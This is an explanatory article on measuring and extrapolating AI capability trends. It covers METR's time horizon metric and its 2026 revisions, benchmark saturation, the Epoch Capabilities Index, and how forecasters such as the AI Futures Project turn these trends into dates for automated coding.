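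An outside check in November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), also found the doubling time more reliable than the horizons themselves. It redid the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain and accounting for failed attempts, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look too short, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

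An AI that could do everything a human expert can, however long it took the human, would have an infinite time horizon. Kwa and colleagues also point out that if anyone builds such a system, the trend must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. Their argument doesn't establish when this would happen.

### The January 2026 revision

In January 2026 METR expanded its original task set into Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228, and it revised 53. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had times from people who successfully completed the task for only five of those 31, so the upper end of the scale depends mostly on estimates.

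The revision left the long-run trend alone but steepened the recent one:

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The original tasks now gave a doubling time of 196 days instead of 212 because METR had added the models released during 2025. The agreement in the top row is weaker evidence than it looks, because both versions of the long-run trend use the same old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not rerun on the new tasks.

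The recent trend steepened because the estimates for older models fell while those for newer models rose. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is within the old estimate's margin of error.

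The choice of starting year changes the doubling time more than the choice of tasks does. A tenfold increase takes about 21 months at 196 days per doubling, but less than ten months at 89 days. Someone who believes progress sped up in 2024 will prefer the faster rate, but it comes from fewer models over a shorter period, and it depends heavily on the long tasks, which few people have completed under timed conditions. If METR's researchers have consistently misjudged how long those tasks take, their estimate of how much AI progress sped up is also wrong.

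### What a time horizon does not mean

In METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa, the original paper's lead author, lists ways people misread the numbers. The most common mistake is to think that a two-hour horizon means the AI works by itself for two hours. The two hours are how long the task takes a person, which indicates how hard it is. When an AI agent succeeds, it is typically several times faster than a person.

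An AI cannot get a long time horizon by doing many short tasks in a row. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. In a task that counts as long, such as debugging a complicated system, each step depends on what the last one revealed.

The horizon also describes a narrow range of work, because METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Rein explains that METR focuses on these fields because it is most worried about AI that is good at them, AI companies concentrate on them, and a computer can easily check the answers. When METR applied the method to other fields, horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes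 for making coffee in the real world, compared with about two hours for software tasks.

Even within software, the comparison is with skilled contractors who have never seen the project before. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own code, and the people who maintained the code solved them 5 to 18 times faster. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. AI models performed roughly as well as one would expect from the contractors' times, and much worse than one would expect from the maintainers' times. In about 30 attempts, they failed to write simple comments in ten files, a job that took a maintainer five minutes. So an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do what an experienced employee does in a day, even before allowing for the messiness of most jobs.

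A manager also can't safely hand over every task shorter than the 50% time horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially where mistakes are serious or hard to spot. METR does not publish a 99% time horizon. Kwa estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty tasks among them. If even 2% of the tasks were faulty, every model's 99% time horizon would be zero.

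### Is every doubling the same size?

METR's logistic curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. If this holds, METR's straight trend line means that AI improves by the same amount every seven months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested the assumption in October 2026 on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

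Nguyen and Fithian used item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing. It estimates how hard each question is, and how able each student is, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They treated the AI models as the students. They let the average difficulty of a task depend on how long the task takes a human, through a curve that was the same for every model and could take any shape as long as it never went down.

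The curve was nearly straight over most of the range, as METR assumes, but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes. An AI whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

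To check that the bend was not a chance feature of the data, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted their curve to four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. The curve predicted better than a straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy, several of which were variants of the Brier score. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the two versions give nearly the same results. The straight line is also a good approximation overall. *BRIDGE* (2026), which also applied item response theory to METR's tasks, found that a straight line in the logarithm of human time accounts for 81% of the variation in difficulty.

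Nguyen and Fithian don't explain the flat stretch, but how METR timed people may partly explain it. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead lengthens the human time without making the task much harder for an AI, which reads almost instantly.

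Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and the flat stretch does not undermine that finding. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time, the rescaled estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's straight line is therefore good evidence that ability, as measured on these tasks, has risen steadily. The labels in minutes and hours are less reliable, particularly for models from the GPT-4 period.

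The distinction matters most when extrapolating the trend. Even if ability keeps rising at the same rate, a forecast in hours also depends on how difficulty increases with human time for tasks longer than any yet tested. If difficulty again barely rises between, say, week-long and month-long tasks, a small gain in ability would carry AI across that range quickly. If it rises steeply there, the horizon could almost stop growing while ability improved as fast as before. METR's data cannot show which is more likely, because no task in it takes longer than about 30 hours. METR already calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

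## What happens to a trend when the benchmark is saturated?

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near its ceiling that it no longer separates them. An ordinary test score then flattens out even if AI keeps improving. A time horizon can keep rising, but its uncertainty grows until nobody can tell how fast it is rising.

### Why scores follow an S-curve

A typical benchmark has many questions of middling difficulty and a few that are very easy or very hard. A weak model that improves a little gains few extra answers. Once its ability reaches the crowded middle, the same improvement gains many, and after that only the hardest questions are left. The score therefore follows an S-shaped curve, usually the logistic one that METR also uses:

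score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here *x* is the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's average difficulty, in arbitrary units. The model's score rises from 50% to 73% when *x* goes from 0 to 1, but only from 95% to 98% when *x* goes from 3 to 4. Someone who saw only the scores would think progress had slowed almost eightfold.

Luck also makes ability harder to measure near the top of a benchmark. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.6 points for a model scoring 50% and 0.3 points for one scoring 99%. The error shrinks as scores approach 100%, but the curve relating ability to score flattens faster, so the uncertainty about the model's ability is five times larger at 99% than at 50%.

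Going from 10% to 90% covers 4.4 units. How many years this requires depends partly on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

Faulty questions lower the highest score a model can legitimately get. If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. A higher score would suggest that the model had memorised the answer key.

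### From MMLU to RE-Bench

When MMLU came out in 2020, the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. Random guessing gives 25%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, already about 90% of the way from guessing to the real ceiling. GPT-4o raised the record to 88.7% in 2024, and GPT-4.1 raised it to 90.2% a year later. Lee notes that AI companies stopped reporting MMLU results after that.

Faulty questions in MMLU hide some of the progress made after GPT-4, which looks negligible from the scores alone. If both models lost the mark on every faulty question, GPT-4 got 7.1% of the questions wrong through its own mistakes and GPT-4.1 got 3.3% wrong. On that assumption, the rate of real mistakes more than halved while the score rose by less than four points.

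Humanity's Last Exam replaced MMLU as a harder test in early 2025. When the exam was released, the best model scored 13.4%. Lee reports that by April 2026 Gemini 3.1 led with 44.7%, which is near the steepest part of the curve, where a score is most informative.

RE-Bench shows how briefly a benchmark can stay informative. METR's current suite includes five of RE-Bench's eight-hour research projects. Claude Opus 4.5 had already mastered one, and its success rates on the other four were 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, scored 100% on three of those four and 86% on the other. Because the tasks are public, METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained on them, and Anthropic said no.

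### Claude Opus 4.6 at the edge of METR's suite

In February 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours. In March, it corrected a modelling mistake that had made its curves too flat, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the new interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and attributes its width to the benchmark being nearly saturated.

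To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few such tasks were left. METR computes the confidence interval by drawing random samples of task families, tasks and attempts from its own data and refitting the curve to each sample. If a sample contains few long tasks that the model failed, the fitted horizon is much longer. This is why the upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower limit is less than half of it.

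The interval from 5.3 to 66 hours spans 3.6 doublings. At 89 days per doubling, the fastest rate METR had measured in January, AI would take nearly 11 months to get from the low end to the high end. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the original estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

The choice of curve-fitting method also affects the estimates. In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR tried eleven other methods. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. METR also checked how well each method predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted them best, and METR's figures imply that it would give Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours.

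Other reasonable choices also lower the estimate:

- Capping every task at 8 hours, in case the longest ones are overestimates, cuts recent models' horizons by 10–15%.
- Using only the private tasks cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because this removes the RE-Bench projects.
- Using only the private tasks and also correcting for errors in the human times gives 5 hours 20 minutes.

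The last figure is barely above the roughly five hours METR had reported for Opus 4.5, although some of these corrections would lower that number too. Opus 4.6 was still the better model, but whether the jump was large or modest depends on choices about which reasonable people could differ. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. ErnestScribbler's outside check fits this view, since treating the human times as uncertain widened the intervals by only 14%.

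The next record-holder, Claude Mythos Preview, was even harder to measure. METR reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" but could not give a useful estimate, because only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

### Metrics have resolution problems too

Suppose a forecasting platform had asked whether METR would report a 50% time horizon of at least 14 hours by the end of March 2026. A moderator who checked METR's page in February would have resolved the question as Yes. One who checked on 31 March would have found an estimate of 12 hours and resolved it as No, even though neither the model nor its answers to the tasks had changed.

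The question writer could prevent this by specifying that the first published value counts, or the value on a given date. But METR has changed its tasks as well as its software, and the January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, so the writer also has to name the version of the suite. A result of "at least 16 hours" would settle a question set at 14 hours but not one set at 20. METR also warns that it may skip some models, so a No might only mean that METR didn't test the model.

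Numbers therefore need resolution criteria as carefully written as those for a Turing test, even if they leave less to argue about.

### Adding longer tasks

The obvious fix is to add harder tasks. METR did so in January 2026, more than doubling the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

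Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. Lee notes that METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. Timing three people on each of 20 such tasks would cost $480,000, and many skilled programmers would have to leave their jobs for a month to take part.

Lee expects tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours to keep the suite useful for at least another couple of years. That looks optimistic, because going from 30 hours to 160 is 2.4 doublings. Those would take about 17 months at the old rate of seven months per doubling, but less than nine months at the rate METR measured in November 2026.

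Evaluators who run out of hard tasks have to rely more on other evidence, which can make them more dependent on the company they are evaluating. In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not put an upper bound on its abilities. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend, partly because of additional evidence from Anthropic. For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's own information, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran few tests of its own, including one that asked the model to do open-ended research and write a report, and a version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly.

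### Linking many benchmarks into one scale

Another repair is to let new benchmarks take over from old ones on a common scale. This is what Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does. The ECI gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assumes that:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The slope shows how sharply a benchmark separates models of similar ability. In a simple example with two benchmarks, both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0:

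| Model | Score on easy benchmark | Score on hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | not tested | −1 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | not tested | 88% | 5 |

A score of 27% means a model's capability is one unit below a benchmark's difficulty, and 88% means it is two units above. If the easy benchmark's difficulty is set at 0, the old model, which scored 27% on it, is at -1, and the middle model, which scored 88%, is at 2. The middle model scored 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3, and the new model, which scored 88% on it, is at 5. The old and new models are therefore six units apart, even though they were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI does this for many models and benchmarks at once by finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores.

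The ECI's zero point and units are arbitrary. Epoch AI originally gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later changed the scale so that it scored 150. This would have invalidated any forecasting question that specified a score but not the index version. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a more recent change meant to give better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

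Linking delays saturation but doesn't prevent it. On the easy benchmark, a capability of 5 gives a score of 99.3% and a capability of 7 gives 99.9%. Because these scores are so close, the scale must include at least one benchmark that the best models can't yet fully solve.

Some forecasters go further and convert ECI scores into time horizons for models that METR cannot measure well. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such conversions with companies' data on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times longer than those OpenAI found internally and 41 times longer than Google's. Some gap is expected because real work is messier than benchmark tasks, but one this large means people should not read the converted hours as hours of ordinary work.

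### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published a new version of METR's time horizon chart, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons grow tenfold in a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. METR also has a second measure of progress, the METR Capability Index (MCI).

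The new doubling time is about 110 days, which is between the January suite's estimates of 131 days for progress since 2023 and 89 days for progress since 2024. The longer tasks therefore did not reveal a dramatic slowdown or speed-up that the old ceiling had hidden.

However, the lengths of the added tasks are estimates, and METR's earlier estimates were usually within a factor of four of the true time. If its estimates for the longest tasks were all four times too high, AI would reach a given horizon two doublings, or about seven months, later than the chart implies.

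Results were weaker on work that requires judgement. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. They still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar was presumably lower than the standard for an evaluation METR would want to use. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

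These tasks matter because a program can't check the answers. Companies train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, especially in coding and mathematics, and benchmark designers prefer the same problems because they are easy to grade. As a result, AI improves fastest on the tasks that are easiest to measure. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks without checkable answers to remain hard to establish. Two ratings such as "clearly below" and "borderline above" show the direction of change but not the doubling time.

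### Does AI capability have equal intervals?

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that even a benchmark that could never saturate would not show whether AI progress was accelerating. Showing that would require an interval scale, on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same rise in temperature. Lewis thinks that no measure of AI capability has such a scale.

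Lewis believes that benchmark scores are only loosely connected to AI capability, so they can suggest which system is better but not by how much. Running speed has the same limitation as a measure of football players. A stopwatch measures speed well, and faster players tend to be better, but a player who runs 10% faster is not necessarily 10% better at football.

How large a gain in time horizon looks depends on whether the axis is linear or logarithmic. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the time horizon rose from about 5 hours to 12. That gain of about 7 hours was larger than all earlier progress combined, but it was only 1.3 doublings, about a tenth of the roughly 13 doublings between GPT-2, which had a time horizon of two seconds, and Opus 4.5.

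The ECI has a subtler version of the problem. In the example above, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two only because the formula uses a logistic curve. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. Lewis considers this fairly minor, since the ranking of the models alone gives much the same picture.

A greater worry is that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, slowing progress could look steady. The ECI's statistics can detect this only by assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, the data can be used to rank models but not to measure the gaps between them. Lewis suggests that the speed-up seen in both the ECI and METR's time horizons in 2024 may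 have come from a shared flaw in measurement, in which case the two do not confirm each other.

The choice of axis became a practical issue in late 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the later training that turns it into an assistant. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss had fallen by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times faster. METR saw no matching break in trend in the ECI or in its own index, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

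A third answer is Anthropic's index, the AECI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR estimates this speed-up and thinks AI's help with research probably explains much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

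*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, offers a different explanation. On the public ECI, the rate of improvement roughly doubled once for each company, in 2024 for OpenAI's models and in late 2025 for Anthropic's. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning training later. If so, the AECI's jump is weak evidence that AI has begun to accelerate its own development.

### Which claims survive

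Lewis's argument is strongest against gradual acceleration, because stretching the axis can straighten any curve that bends slowly upwards. It is weaker against sudden breaks. Suppose someone replaces a capability score *C* with *f*(*C*), where *f* is any smooth function that always rises as *C* does. By the chain rule:

new slope = f′(C) × old slope

*C* is the same just before and just after a break, so a smooth rescaling *f* multiplies both slopes by the same factor, *f*′(*C*), and their ratio does not change. If progress suddenly doubles in speed on one scale, it also doubles in speed on every smooth rescaling of that scale.

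So stretching the axis cannot reconcile OpenAI's loss with the ECI. If the break is real, the two measure partly different abilities. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Techkoll quotes Kaplan as saying that this stage produced large gains on the ECI but almost no change in loss. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra text to work through a problem, which would raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss.

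The chain-rule argument requires the measure to stay the same throughout, which is true of OpenAI's fixed dataset but less so of an index that keeps adding benchmarks. With only 13 models, it is also hard to tell a sharp break from a gradual change. The speed-up in OpenAI's loss ranges from fourfold to tenfold, depending on how METR fits the trend.

Another reply is that forecasters often don't need equal intervals. Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of human time are not equally hard for AI, yet they describe hours as interpretable units. Someone who fears an AI that can carry out a week-long cyberattack wants to know when AI will manage week-long tasks. They don't need to know whether the step from a day to a week takes the same gain in capability as the step from an hour to a day.

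The forecast depends on whether the forecaster extends a straight line on a logarithmic or a linear axis. Suppose a model has a 12-hour horizon and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If the doublings continue, AI reaches 160 hours, or a month of full-time work, in 13 or 14 months. If the horizon instead keeps growing by its current 2.3 hours a month, reaching 160 hours takes more than five years. Horizons have followed a roughly straight line on a logarithmic axis since 2019, which is a good reason to prefer the first forecast for the next few doublings, but a weaker one for tasks much longer than any that METR has tested.

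## Can a trend say when AI becomes dangerous?

A trend can give a date for dangerous AI only after somebody decides what value of the metric counts as dangerous. If the metric keeps doubling at a steady rate, the rest is arithmetic:

date = now + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current value)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left. Suppose the 50% time horizon is now 16 hours, about the longest METR could measure with its January 2026 tasks, and the threshold is 167 hours, or a month of full-time work. The threshold is 10.4 times the current value, which is 3.4 doublings. AI would reach it in 12 months at 3.6 months per doubling, the rate Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026, or in 24 months at the older rate of seven months per doubling.

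| Threshold | Doublings from 16 hours | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 5 | 9 |
| Work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 12 | 24 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 25 | 49 |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 31 | 60 |

The choice of threshold matters as much as the trend. Switching to the slower doubling time adds about a year to the 12-month forecast, and so does assuming that danger begins at a work-year instead of a work-month. METR can measure the doubling time, but no test shows which threshold in the table marks the start of danger.

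The threshold also includes a success rate. Epoch AI notes that a model with a 50% time horizon of one hour had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes and, if one extends the curve, a 99% horizon of less than a minute. Going from one minute to one hour takes 5.9 doublings. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it is 99% reliable would therefore add at least 21 months at the fast rate, assuming the curve keeps its shape.

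The right success rate depends on the danger. A company that hands its research to AI needs reliable work, but a hacker who can try again after each failure can succeed with a much lower rate. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each will succeed at least once 65% of the time. On METR's curve for GPT-5, tasks with a 10% success rate are about 15 times longer than those with a 50% rate. Repeated attempts are rarely independent, so the hacker's advantage is smaller than this calculation implies, but a 50% horizon could still understate what the hacker can do.

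Very long horizons are also hard to interpret. In METR's note on limitations, Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could carry out a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole project alone. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person, so results on them cannot show which interpretation is correct.

### What time horizon would automate coding?

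The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed attempt to choose a threshold. This forecasting group published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates coding and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group forecasts when AI will become an Automated Coder, meaning that an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's original forecasting model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much more progress AI would need to reach that threshold.

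*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes how the forecasts changed in April. Daniel Kokotajlo had assumed that an Automated Coder needs an 80% time horizon of three years. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo cut this to one year and lowered the estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

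In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of roughly an hour. By the formula, reaching three work-years from there requires 12.6 doublings, which would take 69 months at the old rate. Reaching one work-year requires 11 doublings, which would take 44 months at the new rate. Of the 25-month difference, about 9 months come from the lower threshold and 16 from the faster doubling. Both results are later than Kokotajlo's own dates because, in the group's model, each doubling can take less time than the one before.

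Opus 4.6 influenced this forecast in two ways. Its measured horizon added a new point to the trend, and Kokotajlo's impression of the model led him to lower the threshold that the trend had to reach. Lowering it may have been sensible, since the usefulness of a model with a 12-hour horizon is some evidence of what a longer horizon would make possible. But the trend alone would not have produced this forecast, which also depended on Kokotajlo's judgement.

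### titotal's critique

The group's assumption that doublings speed up has drawn more criticism than its thresholds. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then finite:

3.6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 36 months

If each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete took 10% less time than the last, AI would pass every threshold within three years, however high. It would reach tasks of one work-year in 19 months, three work-years in 21 months and a thousand work-years in 30 months. The choice of threshold would then have little effect on the date, but only because of the assumed 10%.

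A blogger who writes as titotal criticized the model behind *AI 2027*. With its median settings and with acceleration starting immediately, time horizons would eventually grow from 1,000 work-years to 10,000 in about five weeks. titotal asked what could cause such a jump, since computing power, data and the number of researchers hardly change in five weeks. The model represented AI's own contribution to research in a separate part, so it might have counted the same effect twice. titotal also showed that quite different curves fit the same few data points, and objected to a published graph that compared new AI models with a simplified curve instead of the model's actual output.

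Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledged several mistakes and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and challenged critics to make a better forecast. Lifland apologised for the graph, agreed that the number of freely chosen parameters was a reason to distrust the results, and later thought it plausible that the corrections would move the median significantly.

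titotal concluded that people should make plans that work under extreme uncertainty instead of relying on forecasts like this one. A defender of the scenario replied that anyone so uncertain should also take 2027 seriously. The two positions are compatible, and neither supports a precise date. By Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, measurable progress has run at roughly 65–75% of the scenario's pace.

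titotal's main objection also applies to the model's successor. Nobody knows how much faster than exponentially time horizons will grow, if they do, and Kwa points out in METR's note that changing this one parameter can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

### Uplift and revenue as alternatives

By August the group itself was dissatisfied with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they do not know what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue.

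Uplift is how much AI assistance speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20:

5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The threshold matters less here than for time horizons. The required uplift in the group's full model is 32, and using that number makes the date less than four months later.

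Nobody knows the current uplift. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees put it at 4 in an April survey. With everything else unchanged, a current uplift of 4 brings the Automated Coder forward to September 2027, while 1.04 delays it to April 2030. The new method replaces an uncertain threshold with an uncertain starting point, which is still an improvement because researchers can measure today's uplift with better experiments, whereas nobody can yet observe an Automated Coder.

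The doubling time also depends on employees' opinions. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's latest model was unusually good for its date. They argue that employees who always exaggerate to the same degree would not distort the growth rate. But if employees have become more enthusiastic over time, the surveys would overstate growth.

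Revenue has the advantage that customers pay only for work they value. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release. But prices and competition also affect revenue, and a forecaster still has to decide how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found "somewhat encouraging". The agreement would mean more if different people had chosen the inputs to each method without seeing the other results. The three forecasters' overall views, which assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, were much further apart:

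| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These close colleagues use the same model and data. They nearly agree on the earliest plausible date but differ by 40 years on the latest.

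In November, the group turned to a further milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect it in 2027, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice its historical rate. They extrapolated several quantities, including the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated and employees' estimates of uplift, and got dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

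### How well do AI agents do real research tasks?

Hours on a benchmark may not correspond to hours of real work. The best public evidence on this comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, which covers tasks that the company's researchers handed to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share that agents completed without human help:

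| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied widely by type of task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code for running and serving models.

OpenAI's method has weaknesses that METR's does not. In an earlier September report of the same title, OpenAI says that an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, leaving out unclear cases, and that the human times are estimates. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the rise since March could come from stronger models or from better choices about which tasks to delegate.

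Requiring agents to work without help also makes a considerable difference. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent that needs a few corrections may still save its user several hours, but it could not carry out a long project unsupervised.

METR's logistic curve can turn these percentages into rough time horizons. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours represent the two bands, the 50% horizon grew from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes. A curve through two points is a crude estimate, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the five-month doubling time falls between METR's fast and slow doubling times, although the horizons are much shorter than METR's.

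### Naam's comparison

Naam makes the gap between benchmarks and real work the centre of a case against forecasts based on time horizons. Naam takes OpenAI's data and similar data from Google, estimates the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, and compares it with what the forecasts imply. For METR's trend, Naam uses time horizons converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The results show how many times longer the forecast horizons are than the internal ones:

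| Compared with internal data | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| ECI conversion for the same model | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI conversion for the best model on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The converted horizon in the bottom row is 26.7 hours, so Naam estimates the real horizon at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

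If growth is exponential, large ratios mean only modest delays. If real work always lagged behind benchmarks by a factor of 33, AI would reach any threshold in real work five doublings later than on benchmarks, which is 18 months at the fast rate. A factor of 133 would mean a delay of about 25 months. Naam's second finding, that the gap is widening, matters more for dates. If it keeps widening, the delay will grow too, and no fixed correction to the benchmark trend will give the right date.

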